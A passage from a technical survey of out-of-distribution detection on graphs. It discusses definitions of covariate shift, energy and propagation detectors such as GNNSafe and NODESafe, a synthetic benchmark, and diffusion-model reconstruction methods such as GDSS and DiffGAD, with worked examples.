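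The argument applies well to drug discovery, where chemists screen large collections partly to find active compounds unlike the known ones. A detector that flagged every new scaffold would flag many of the compounds they most want to find. Detectors also reject many correct predictions. When *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) set seven image detectors to reject 75% of pictures of new classes, all seven discarded significantly more correct predictions on covariate-shifted pictures than on ordinary ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that many users may prefer a model that copes with mild covariate shift to a detector that only reports it.

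Full-spectrum detection is safe only if the classifier is accurate in the new domain. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a standard GNN correctly identified 78% of digits in the training colours and 29% in the test colour. A full-spectrum detector with no errors would accept every digit in the new colour, although the classifier would misclassify most of them.

A second group of researchers think a detector should flag the covariate shifts that the model cannot handle. Averly and Chao proposed this idea under the name model-specific OOD, and *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested it. Under model-specific OOD, as in Guérin and colleagues' argument about a model's scope, a detector should accept only the inputs that the model classifies correctly, so it should reject all inputs of unknown classes.

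Baek and colleagues displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen and took 202,000 photographs of them under different lighting and camera settings. The photographs' detection scores covered the whole range from those of typical ID pictures to those of unknown classes, so labelling all of them ID or all of them OOD produced many errors. Some photographs had lost the details any model would need to identify the object, even though its class had not changed. On a graph, missing transactions could have the same effect.

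Anthony and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They treated 2,358 photographs with ink marks as OOD because ink makes the models less accurate, even though it does not change the diagnosis. Hospital records do not show which photographs contain ink, so the only way to find them is to check the images.

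A weakness of this position is that the correct decision for an input depends on the model. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) makes this point about Averly and Chao's approach. If a team retrains its model, some inputs change from "accept" to "reject" even though the data are the same. Lucky guesses are also a problem. When a model guesses at random between two classes, it is right half the time, so under this rule the detector should accept half of those inputs. It makes more sense to apply the rule to groups of similar inputs and flag a group when the model's error rate on it is too high.

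The strictest position is to flag any change of source. A team usually validates a model on data from particular sources, and the model's accuracy figures may not apply to others. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, includes covariate shift between medical centres and patient groups among the changes to detect, and notes that further training on the flagged images can help improve the model. Detecting changes of source also requires no labels from the new source, and no one has to decide in advance which changes are harmless.

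Flagging every change can produce too many alarms. Under the medical survey's definition, an image is shifted if even one property, such as the viewing angle or the scanner settings, differs from that of every training image. With enough properties, almost every image would qualify. A simple lookup can also find many changes of source. Software can compute a molecule's scaffold and compare it with those in the training set, and a transaction comes with a date. A learned detector is more useful for changes that no record or simple rule reveals, such as a new pattern of payments among accounts.

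Accepting inputs from a new domain makes sense when the team has evidence that the model works there. Without that evidence, it is safer to flag inputs from a new source, as long as someone has time to check them.

### Degrees of shift

Domains often differ by degree, although the positions so far treat each one as either familiar or new. For example, pyridine is a six-atom ring like benzene, with a nitrogen atom in place of one carbon. Under the usual definition the two are different scaffolds, so a molecule built on pyridine could count as OOD for a model trained on benzene compounds. Adding a chain of ten carbon atoms to a benzene compound changes the molecule much more but leaves the scaffold the same.

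Some image benchmarks treat "African bush elephant" as a new class for a model already trained on "African elephant". *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the difficulty of drawing such boundaries to the sorites paradox, in which removing grains of sand one at a time from a heap leaves no clear point where it stops being a heap. It therefore proposes measuring how far each picture has shifted instead of sorting pictures into ID and OOD.

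They used CLIP, which represents pictures and text in a shared form, and split its representation into content and style parts. For each part, they measured a picture's shift as its distance from the nearest ID picture and divided the distances into eight levels. They then tested eight detectors. The AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest. Changes in style had much less effect on real photographs. On computer-generated pictures with extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors gave higher detection scores as the style moved further from that of the ID pictures.

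Bazhenov and colleagues' splits by closeness to the most popular node show how much the choice of cut-off matters on graphs.

| Share of nodes treated as ID | Average drop in accuracy on OOD nodes | AUROC for detecting OOD nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 85% |
| 70% | 5% | 79% |
| 90% | 1% | 73% |

The shift looks harmful and fairly easy to detect with the cut-off at 50%, but almost harmless and harder to detect at 90%. The difference arises partly because a larger ID group gives the model more varied nodes to learn from. Even so, claims that a GNN loses accuracy on distant nodes, or that a detector can find them, depend on the cut-off the researchers chose.

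A team can set the cut-off at the degree of shift where the model makes enough errors to justify reviews. Finding that point requires labelled examples at several degrees of shift, which a team often lacks when it first deploys a model.

### The assumption that labels keep their meaning

Covariate shift requires P(Y | X) to stay the same, but training data cannot confirm this for inputs unlike any in the training set. Suppose each graph represents a colored digit, and all training digits are red or yellow. In one possible world, a cyan 6 has the label 6. In another, cyan means the digit should be read upside down, so the same graph has the label 9. Both worlds produce the same training data, so no algorithm can distinguish them from those data alone, however many red and yellow digits the data include.

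People can tell whether the assumption holds for digits because they know how the labels work, but for molecules and payments it needs evidence. Gui and colleagues use prior knowledge to choose which features to vary, and acknowledge that features unrelated to the label can be hard to separate from those merely associated with it. Wang, Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the neighbourhood pattern behind each label is the same in every environment. Bazhenov and colleagues argue that covariate shift is rarely pure in practice and usually occurs together with concept shift.

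In Zheng and colleagues' blood-brain barrier data, far fewer of the most remote molecules crossed the barrier, which shows that scaffold novelty can be related to the label. This does not prove that P(Y | X) changed, because the remote molecules also differ in structure, which may explain why fewer of them cross. But scaffold, unlike the colour of a digit, is relevant to the label, so a detector trained to ignore it could discard useful information.

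Several training domains can provide indirect evidence. If the relation between structure and activity is the same across five scaffold families, it is more likely to hold for a sixth. This is still an extrapolation, and it is least reliable for the most unusual scaffolds.

Users care most about whether the model's predictions are still accurate in the new domain, and labels from that domain test this directly. Suppose a laboratory tests 60 randomly chosen compounds from a new family of scaffolds and finds that the model was right about all of them. If the model's true error rate on that family were 5% or more, the chance of this result would be at most 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. The laboratory then has good reason to stop flagging that family, but it would need new tests before accepting predictions for another.

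## Detectors without diffusion models, and a controlled test of them

Most of the graph detectors that Cai and colleagues survey work without a diffusion model. Some compute a detection score from the outputs of a classifier already in use. Others learn what in-distribution nodes or graphs look like and flag any that differ from them.

### Maximum softmax probability and energy

A classifier gives each input one output per class, f₁, f₂ and so on, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities:

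pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class probability in a classifier's softmax output. A low MSP means no class stands out, so a detector can use 1 − MSP as the detection score.

Energy combines the outputs in a different way:

E = −T log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, often set to 1. A higher energy suggests that a node is OOD. The table compares the two scores for four nodes and three classes, with T = 1.

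| Node | Outputs | Probabilities | 1 − MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.06 | −4.07 |
| B | (0, −3, −4) | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.58 | −1.86 |
| D | (5, 5, 4) | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.58 | −5.86 |

Subtracting 4 from each of A's outputs gives B's. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out of the probabilities, but it raises the energy by 4. If B is an unfamiliar node with weak outputs for every class, its higher energy reveals this, while its MSP is the same as A's. Energy can also mislead, since node D has the lowest energy of the four even though two classes tie for its highest output.

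Wu and colleagues give a reason to expect low energy on ID nodes. They prove that ordinary classifier training tends to lower it. A small training step of size η, applied directly to the outputs, changes the energy by about

−η(p_y − Σⱼ pⱼ²),

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. For node A, if the first class is correct, the bracket is 0.94 − 0.88 = 0.06, so the energy falls. But the result covers only ID nodes. Unfamiliar nodes pass through the same weights, and their energy can fall as well. The training loss also stays the same when a constant is added to all of a node's outputs, so it does not fix their overall level.

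### GNNSafe and the spreading of energies

Wu and colleagues' detector, GNNSafe, computes each node's energy from a trained GNN and then spreads the energies along the edges. In each step, node i gets the new energy

αEᵢ + (1 − α) × (average energy of its neighbours).

They use α = 0.5 and two steps, and the GNN needs no further training. Suppose an OOD node has a misleadingly low energy of −4 and its neighbours, also OOD, have −1. One step raises the node's energy to −2.5, closer to the rest of its group. If an OOD node with energy −1 has only ID neighbours at −4, the same step lowers its energy to −2.5 and makes it harder to detect. On a ring where ID and OOD nodes alternate with the same energies, one step gives every node −2.5, and the detector can no longer separate them.

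Ma, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that spreading scores very probably helps if edges within the ID group and within the OOD group are much more likely than edges between the groups. If edges between the groups are at least as likely, spreading probably has no effect or does harm. Their conference poster illustrates this with two six-node graphs. Spreading raises the error rate from 0 to 100% in the graph where most edges are between the groups, and cuts it from 33% to 16% in the graph where most are within them.

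A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each node takes the plain average of its d neighbours' scores, a share s of those neighbours belongs to its own group, and scores vary independently within each group. Averaging multiplies the gap between the groups' mean scores by 2s − 1 and the scatter within each group by 1/√d. The gap relative to the scatter therefore changes by the factor

(2s − 1)√d.

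With 12 neighbours and s = 0.8, the factor is 2.1, so separation doubles. With s = 0.6, the factor is 0.7, so separation falls. Averaging reduces scatter but never widens the gap between the groups. The reduction in scatter outweighs any narrowing of the gap only when few edges cross between the groups.

Wu and colleagues' own results fit this account. The table gives AUROC with and without spreading.

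| Test | Where the OOD nodes are | Energy alone | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, new links | In a separately generated graph | 71.7% | 87.5% |
| Twitch, other regions | In separate graphs | 51.2% | 66.8% |
| Arxiv, later papers | In the same graph | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Amazon, new classes | In the same graph | 93.8% | 97.4% |
| Cora, new classes | In the same graph | 91.4% | 92.8% |

The two largest gains come from tests in which no edge joins an ID node to an OOD node, so spreading could not mix the energies of the two groups. In a deployed transaction monitor it could, because accounts running a new kind of scam trade with ordinary accounts. The new-class tests also left less room for improvement, since energy alone already did well there. In a version of GNNSafe trained with OOD examples, AUROC rose and then fell as the number of spreading steps increased from 1 to 64, because the energies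 of different nodes became too similar.

Spreading does worst on heterophilic graphs, where edges mostly join nodes of different classes. In *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that spreading cut average AUROC from 70.0% to 55.2% on three heterophilic graphs, but raised it from 77.2% to 80.9% on two homophilic graphs, where neighbours usually share a class.

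However, class similarity is different from ID-OOD mixing. Two neighbours from different known classes are both ID, so averaging their energies need not hide anything. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the steepest fall, from 91.9% to 34.4%, came on the Chameleon graph with artificially changed links. They mainly followed Wu and colleagues' procedures, and if the OOD nodes were in a separate graph here too, mixing between ID and OOD nodes cannot explain the fall.

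Two later methods try to limit the damage from spreading energies between neighbours. Ma and colleagues add edges among training nodes, all of which are known to be ID, choosing nodes with many links to confidently classified test nodes and few to doubtful ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Graph OOD Detection via Plug-and-Play Energy-based Evaluation and Propagation*, give a neighbour more weight when its energy is similar to the node's own. Under their formula, an OOD node with energy −1 and two ID neighbours at −4 moves only to −1.27, whereas a plain average of the three would be −3. However, an OOD node with a misleadingly low energy also gets less correction from its OOD neighbours, and that correction was the main benefit of spreading.

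### NODESafe's correction

Spreading also carries extreme values from node to node. Suppose an ID node at −4 has two ID neighbours, one at −4 and the other at +6 because its outputs all happen to be low. After one step, the first node is at −1.5, and a detector may flag it even though its own outputs were ordinary.

*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) traces such extremes to the constant that a classifier can add to all its outputs without affecting its probabilities. Its method, NODESafe, adds two penalties to the training loss. The first is the variance, across nodes, of the length of the output vector (the square root of the sum of its squared outputs), divided by the mean length. The second is the same ratio for the sum of the outputs. Nodes C and D in the earlier example have identical probabilities, but their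 sums are 2 and 14 and their lengths are 1.4 and 8.1, so the penalties push the two sums closer together, and likewise the two lengths.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID nodes, GNNSafe missed 73% of the OOD nodes in Cora's changed-links test, and NODESafe missed 26%. For new classes, the share missed fell only from 31% to 29% on Cora, but from 36% to 25% on PubMed, another citation graph. The penalties make energies more comparable across nodes but add no information about what an unknown class looks like.

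### Density models and a contrastive detector

A density model estimates how common each kind of input is in the ID data, and a detector built on one flags inputs with low density. Graph detectors usually apply the model to embeddings, the vectors a network computes for nodes.

The Graph Posterior Network (GPN) first computes an embedding from a node's own features. For each known class, it then estimates the density at that embedding with a normalizing flow, a network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. GPN converts the densities into pseudo-counts, which act like numbers of supporting examples, and spreads them along the edges. The total pseudo-count distinguishes two situations in which MSP is low. Pseudo-counts of (20, 20, 0) mean that a node resembles two known classes equally, while (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) means that it resembles none of them. Only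 the second case, where the total is low, suggests that the node is OOD.

Chen and colleagues' detector, DeGEM, computes embeddings that already include the graph's structure, then learns an energy function f over them instead of deriving energy from classifier outputs. This function defines a density proportional to exp(−f(h)) for an embedding h. Training lowers f on the embeddings of real nodes and raises it on artificial embeddings, which DeGEM samples from its current density by repeatedly moving a point towards lower energy and adding noise. DeGEM does not spread energies between nodes. Its average AUROC on the three heterophilic graphs was 97.6%, compared with 76.9% for GPN.

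Most of this gain depends on the embeddings, because a density model can use only the information they retain. On four graphs, classifier energy averaged 76.9%, while a learned energy function on embeddings from ordinary classifier training averaged 72.2%. The latter average rose to 87.8% when the researchers also trained the embeddings to distinguish real nodes from nodes with shuffled features, and to 95.6% when the embeddings combined information from several distances.

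GOOD-D detects whole OOD graphs and needs no class labels. It describes each training graph in complementary ways and uses contrastive learning to make descriptions of the same graph similar and those of different graphs dissimilar. It does this for nodes, whole graphs and groups of graphs. When the descriptions of a test graph are dissimilar, GOOD-D gives it a high detection score. Its original tests paired ten ID data sets with OOD graphs from other data sets, so classes, features and structure could change together.

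### A test with one change at a time

To separate these changes, Cai and colleagues built artificial graphs for their survey. Each graph has 1,200 nodes in three equal classes, and each node has 16 features and about 12 neighbours. The features of node i are

xᵢ = 3e + rᵢv + noise,

where e is a direction specific to the node's class, v is a direction common to all classes, and rᵢ is a hidden role of +1 or −1. The noise has variance 1 in every direction except one, u₁, where it has variance 4. About 2, 4 or 8 of a node's 12 neighbours share its class, which makes the graph heterophilic, neutral or homophilic.

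The detectors trained on graphs with only ID nodes. In the main tests, a random half of the nodes in each test graph were OOD, and Cai and colleagues changed them in one of four ways:

- **Feature shift.** They rotated the OOD nodes' features by 45° in the plane of u₁ and a second direction, u₂. This changes how the features vary together but says nothing about class.
- **Structural shift.** They rewired edges so that OOD nodes tended to have neighbours with the same hidden role. Every node kept its features and its number of neighbours, and the number of edges between each pair of classes stayed the same.
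- **New classes.** They turned each class direction by 60° towards a direction that no training class used.
- **Combined shift.** They applied the feature and structural shifts together.

The survey ran eight detectors (MSP, energy, GNNSafe, NODESafe, GPN, DeGEM, TIDE and GOLD) on ten data sets for each type of graph. TIDE separates the information in a node's features from that in its links, and GOLD trains against artificial OOD embeddings. The survey used variants of the released code for TIDE, DeGEM and GOLD.

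On the feature, structural and combined shifts, every average AUROC was between 48.9% and 51.5%, which is about chance. On new classes, the averages ranged from 45.1% to 63.6%, while a simple density model of the raw features, with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance, reached about 80%.

The next table gives the share of new-class nodes that each detector accepted when the threshold was set to accept at least 95% of ID nodes. A detector that scored nodes at random would accept about 95% of the new-class nodes.

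| Detector | Heterophilic | Neutral | Homophilic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.7% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| Energy | 91.5% | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| TIDE | 91.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| DeGEM | 87.6% | 95.2% | 89.3% |
| GPN | 92.2% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
| GNNSafe | 91.6% | 92.7% | 90.4% |
| NODESafe | 92.5% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| GOLD | 96.9% | 96.6% | 91.6% |

DeGEM on heterophilic graphs had the best result, but it caught only about one in eight new-class nodes, and its results varied widely between data sets. On the other three shifts, the detectors accepted about 94% to 96% of OOD nodes. On homophilic graphs, the classifier used by MSP, energy and GNNSafe was right on 98.4% of ID nodes, yet the three detectors had AUROCs of only 61.0%, 60.8% and 58.6% on new classes, so poor classification does not explain their weak detection.

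### Reading the near-chance results

The design explains much of the difference between the density model and the others. After a 60° turn, a new class's centre lies 1.5 units along the old class direction, down from 3, and 2.6 units along a direction in which the training classes did not differ. A classifier uses the old direction to separate the known classes, but the new direction does not help it do so. The density model covers all 16 features. The average squared distance from the class centre, measured in units of the noise, is 16 for ID nodes and 16 + 3² = 25 for new-class nodes.

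The density model also had an advantage it would lack on real data, since its form (one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance) almost exactly matched the process that generated the features. Its 80% shows that the features contained a usable signal that the other detectors missed, but not that a Gaussian model would beat GPN or DeGEM on graphs of payments or papers.

The test conditions were unfavourable for GNNSafe because a random half of the nodes were OOD, so about half of each node's neighbours belonged to the other group. This corresponds to s = 0.5 in the earlier calculation, where averaging over neighbours removes the whole gap. On neutral graphs, spreading lowered the AUROC for new classes from 59.9% to 57.5%. Real fraud might cluster more, and spreading could then help.

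The feature shift was also hard to detect by design. It raises the average squared distance only from 16 to about 17, while that distance has a standard deviation of 5 to 6 among ID nodes. If u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal to the other directions, even the optimal score based on a node's features, which requires knowing the exact rotation, has an AUROC of 73%. The structural shift is even harder to detect by comparing neighbours' features, because sharing a class adds 9 to the dot product of two nodes' feature vectors, whereas sharing a role changes it only from −1 to +1. The rewiring also changed the neighbourhoods of ID nodes next to OOD ones.

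All eight detectors performed at chance on the feature shift, which is a failure if they are meant to detect a change of source. If they are meant to detect new classes, ignoring the shift is correct, because it leaves each node's class and the probability of each class given the raw features unchanged. Even then, their chance performance is weak evidence that they work, because they also accepted roughly nine in ten of the new-class nodes.

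No test combined new classes with a covariate shift, and none of the eight detectors used a diffusion model. The results therefore give a baseline for methods such as GDDA but do not test those methods' central claim that a detector can reject an unknown class while accepting a known class from a new domain.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong questions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that changing the scoring formula cannot fix detectors that rely on a classifier trained on in-distribution data, because their scores are not the probability that an input came from a different distribution. MSP and energy measure how strongly the classifier's outputs support the known classes, and feature-distance detectors measure how far an input's embedding lies from the training embeddings.

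Its first evidence comes from the embeddings of a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of them correctly, but its embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Nothing in the task had required the network to separate the two. A distance-based detector got an AUROC of 53.7% on the dogs.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on ID and OOD embeddings from larger networks to find out how much information the embeddings lacked. Even with examples of both groups, it could not fully separate them on the harder data sets, so no other detector using the same embeddings could either. Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in the embedding raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one OOD data set made detection worse on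 others.

Classifier uncertainty fails for a different reason. An ID photograph that contains several objects may have several correct labels, which lowers its MSP. Detectors based on classifier outputs had an AUROC of only about 60% at separating such photographs from pictures of new classes. Predictions for striped textures, an OOD category, were as confident as those for ID photographs. Across 14 networks, these detectors missed more than 60% of OOD pictures on average when they accepted 95% of ID ones.

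Density models avoid the classifier but have a related weakness. By Bayes' rule,

P(OOD | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)),

where p is the density of ID inputs, q is the density of OOD inputs and π is the share of inputs that are OOD. A density model supplies only p. In the paper's example, ID values come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD values from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A detector with the correct ID density flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives higher detection scores to larger values and gets 92%. A more accurate model of the ID data can thus be a worse detector.

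The best reply to this argument is that the wrong model detects better only when its error happens to be in the direction of the OOD data. If the OOD values in the same example were centred on −2, the wrong model's AUROC would drop to 8%, while the correct model's would stay at 86%. A team that does not know where unfamiliar inputs will appear therefore has good reason to choose the accurate model, even though it is not optimal for any particular q. The argument still rules out a guarantee of good detection, but an imperfect score can be useful, and only tests on plausible shifts can establish how useful it is.

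The case against using uncertainty is also weaker when the aim is to prevent mistakes. A photograph with several possible labels is ID, but a low MSP may still be a good reason for a person to look at it. Some poor results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that had put one of the training classes in its OOD set, and correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents its finding as complementary to the "wrong questions" argument, because repairing a faulty benchmark doesn't remove the limits of a classifier's embeddings.

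The evidence on graphs supports the objection to classifier-based scores more than it supports rejecting all detectors trained on ID data. On Cai and colleagues' artificial graphs, a classifier with 98.4% accuracy was a poor basis for finding new classes, although the features contained the necessary information. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training embeddings to keep more information than is needed to separate the known classes could partly fix this.

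Another remedy is to train on examples of OOD inputs, which stand in for q. GDDA does this by training an energy-based detector on artificial examples. The "wrong questions" paper tested a simple version with photographs, training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "OOD" class. The network then recognized bottles and cans as OOD, because they resemble cups, but did not recognize hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

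## Diffusion models on graphs and detection by reconstruction

GDDA gets its artificial examples from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into data resembling its training set. A diffusion model can also be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs directly. The usual method is to add noise to an input, have the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original.

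### Adding noise to a graph

A score-based diffusion model starts with a fixed process that gradually replaces a graph G₀ with noise. At time t, the graph changes by

dG = f_t(G) dt + g_t dw.

The first term, the drift, usually shrinks the graph's entries towards zero. In the second, dw is a tiny amount of random Gaussian noise and g_t sets its strength. Nothing in this process needs training. In the usual versions it also has a shortcut, because the noisy graph at any time has a simple form:

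G_t = m G₀ + σε.

Here m is the share of the original signal that remains, σ is the accumulated noise level, and ε is standard Gaussian noise. A program can therefore reach any noise level in one step.

In ethanol's adjacency matrix, the entry for the two bonded carbons is 1, and the entry for the outer carbon and the oxygen, which are not bonded, is 0. With m = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the noisy entries have means of 0.8 and 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the bond is still fairly visible. With m = 0.1 and σ = 0.99, it is almost impossible to tell which pair was bonded.

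Noising also makes every entry in the adjacency matrix non-zero as soon as it begins, even though most pairs of nodes in a large network have no edge. The survey *Generative Diffusion Models on Graphs* (2023) warns that this can destroy a sparse graph's structure within a few steps, leaving the model little to learn from at higher noise levels.

### The score function and how denoising trains it

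Reversing the process requires the score function, ∇ log p_t(G_t), where p_t is the density of noisy graphs at time t. This gradient has one number for each entry of the graph and points in the direction in which p_t increases fastest.

Suppose each input is a single number, and ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If m² + σ² = 1, the noisy values have the same distribution, and the score function is −x. The score is zero at x = 0 and −3 at x = 3, a strong pull back towards the bulk of the data.

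For real graphs nobody knows p_t, so a network cannot learn its gradient directly. Denoising provides a substitute. The trainer takes a clean input x₀, adds noise to get x_t, and asks the network to predict

−(x_t − m x₀)/σ²,

which is known because the trainer added the noise. With x₀ = 1, m = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, the noisy value is 1.1 and the target is −0.83.

Many different clean inputs could have produced the same noisy value, each with its own target. A network that minimizes squared error learns the average of those targets, and that average is exactly the score function:

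∇ log p_t(x_t) = average of −(x_t − m x₀)/σ² over the clean inputs that could have produced x_t.

Rearranging this gives Tweedie's formula, which turns the score function into a denoiser:

average clean input given x_t = (x_t + σ² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / m.

A network that has learned the score function can estimate the clean input from any noisy version of it. The estimate assumes that the clean input came from the training population, and detection by reconstruction depends on that assumption.

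### The reverse equation and GDSS

Running time backwards from noise to data, the graph follows

dG = [f_t(G) − g_t² ∇ log p_t(G)] dt + g_t dw.

Because dt is now negative, the minus sign moves the graph in the direction of the score function, towards more probable graphs. A program takes many small steps, calling the network at each one. This produces a new graph if the program starts from pure noise, or a reconstruction of the input if it starts from a partly noised version of that input.

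Jo, Lee and Hwang (2022), in *Score-based Generative Modeling of Graphs via the System of Stochastic Differential Equations*, split the equation into one for the node features X and one for the adjacency matrix A. Their model, GDSS, solves the two together:

dX = [f₁(X) − g₁² ∇_X log p_t(X, A)] dt + g₁ dw₁

dA = [f₂(A) − g₂² ∇_A log p_t(X, A)] dt + g₂ dw₂

One network estimates the gradient for X and another the gradient for A. Both use message passing, so renumbering the nodes only renumbers the output. Both also take the whole noisy graph as input, so they can use the constraints between atoms and bonds. For example, a small entry in A between two atoms is less likely to be a real bond if one of them is an oxygen that already has two bonds.

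Jo and colleagues tested the value of this link with a version that generates atoms first and bonds afterwards. On ZINC250k, a collection of drug-like molecules, 92.4% of this version's molecules obeyed the rules of chemical bonding without correction, compared with 97.0% for GDSS. On the smaller molecules of QM9, it reached 94.5%, compared with 95.7% for GDSS.

Generation is slow. GDSS needed 31 seconds to generate 128 graphs of 12 to 20 nodes, and 158 seconds for 128 protein graphs of up to 125 nodes. The network for the adjacency matrix A processes every pair of nodes, so its computation grows with the square of the number of nodes.

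### Two uses of a diffusion model in a detector

The score function is a gradient with a component for every entry of a noisy graph, whereas the detection score is one number for the whole input. A large gradient does not by itself mean a high detection score.

A diffusion model can provide a detection score for a test input, either from the reconstruction error or from the likelihood that the model assigns to the input, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025). Both require running the model on every input, which takes time.

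Alternatively, the diffusion model can generate graphs for another detector to use as training examples or as references for comparison. It can generate them before deployment and need not run afterwards. The detector's quality then depends on whether the generated graphs resemble those it receives in deployment.

Reconstruction rests on the premise that a model trained on ID graphs rebuilds them better than OOD graphs. The single-number example shows why this is plausible. With m² = σ² = ½, Tweedie's formula gives a denoiser that multiplies the noisy value by 0.71. For a clean input x, its average squared error is

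0.25x² + 0.25.

A typical ID input, with x² = 1, has an error of 0.5. An OOD input at x = 3 has an error of 2.5, because the denoiser moves it towards the values in the training data.

The noise level has to be a compromise. If it is too low, the input's unusual features survive and the model copies them. If it is too high, the model returns a typical graph unrelated to the input, so even ID graphs have large reconstruction errors. *SurvAD* (2026), a paper on finding defects in images, describes the ideal reconstruction as a selective edit that keeps every normal detail and removes only the anomaly.

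### Rebuilding a node's neighbourhood

In *Anomaly Detection in Networks via Score-Based Generative Models*, Gavrilev and Burnaev (2023) use GDSS to find outlier nodes, which are unlike most others in the same network. They treat the network as a collection of ego-graphs, one for each node, and train GDSS on them. Because the computation required grows with the square of the number of nodes, they cap the size of an ego-graph and keep a random part of any larger one, always including the central node.

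To score a node, they add noise to its ego-graph at four levels, three times each, and rebuild all 12 noisy versions. The score is the sum of the differences between the original ego-graph and the 12 rebuilt ones. Giving more weight to errors at low noise, where more of the original signal remains, changed the results little.

They measure the difference in two ways. The matrix distance compares the entries of the two graphs directly:

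(1 − b) ‖A − Â‖ / N² + b ‖X − X̂‖ / (NF).

Here Â and X̂ are the rebuilt matrices, N is the number of nodes, F is the number of features, and b sets the balance between links and features. Each ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Dividing by N² is meant to stop large ego-graphs from scoring high just because they are large, but it overcorrects. If a tenth of the entries in A are wrong by 1, ‖A − Â‖/N² is 0.032 for an ego-graph of 10 nodes and 0.0032 for one of 100. A well-connected node can therefore look more normal than a poorly connected one that the model reconstructs equally well.

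The other measure is the change in Dirichlet energy, which describes how much features differ between linked nodes. It is unrelated to the energy that detectors compute from a classifier's outputs. Gavrilev and Burnaev divide it by the total size of the features:

Σ ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖² / ‖X‖².

The sum runs over all edges, and dᵢ is the number of edges at node i. For two nodes joined by one edge, features of 1 and −1 give (1 + 1)²/2 = 2, the highest possible value, and features of 1 and 1 give 0. If the model makes an unusual node resemble its neighbour, the energy changes a lot. But if it reconstructs features of (1, 1) as (5, 5), the energy stays at 0, so this measure does not detect the error.

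### Mixed results on outliers

Gavrilev and Burnaev tested both measures on six networks with naturally occurring outliers. The table gives the average AUROC over 20 runs. It also includes the best result among 13 older methods on each network and results for DiffGAD, a later diffusion method.

| Network | Matrix distance | Energy change | DiffGAD | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 74.5% | 51.3% | 93.4% | 98.9% |
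| Reddit | 44.4% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 57.2% |
| Disney | 65.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 57.6% |
| Books | 56.9% | 52.4% | 66.4% | 62.2% |
| Enron | 44.0% | 36.5% | 71.6% | 59.3% |
| DGraph | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 52.4% | 60.9% |

The matrix distance beat every older method on Disney, although its results there had a standard deviation of 11 points. On Reddit and Enron it did worse than chance, which means the model tended to rebuild outliers slightly better than ordinary nodes. On DGraph, the largest network, neither version finished within the 24-hour limit.

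GDSS also had a general bias towards lower Dirichlet energy. Its rebuilt ego-graphs were either smoother than the originals, with neighbours more alike, or sparser. A model with this bias changes a normal node a lot if it naturally differs from its neighbours, and changes an outlier little if it blends in, as fraudsters often try to do.

*DiffGAD* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) avoids the computation needed to process whole ego-graphs by applying diffusion to short node vectors. It first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node into a vector and then expands the vectors back into features and links. The diffusion model adds noise to the vectors and removes it, and the autoencoder's second half turns the result back into a graph. The diffusion step took a fraction of a second in the paper's timing test, and the method could process DGraph.

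On its own, though, diffusion contributed little. Across the five smaller networks, the autoencoder had an average AUROC of 61.3%, and adding a plain diffusion model raised it to 62.5%. The full method reached 68.4% by using two diffusion models, one ordinary and one that also receives a summary of what most nodes have in common. It combines their noise predictions as

(1 + λ) × ordinary prediction − λ × common prediction.

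With λ = 2, the formula combines predictions of 0.5 and 0.4 into 0.7. It amplifies how a node differs from the common pattern, so features shared by outliers and ordinary nodes have less influence.

Choosing DiffGAD's settings is hard for a team without labelled outliers, because the best noise level was low for Weibo but higher for Books and Disney. DiffGAD was close to chance on DGraph, where isolation forest, an older method that ignores the links, reached 60.9%. Comparisons on Enron need particular care, because Li and colleagues reran the older methods and got very different figures from the published ones. One method's score fell from 73.1% to 59.3%.

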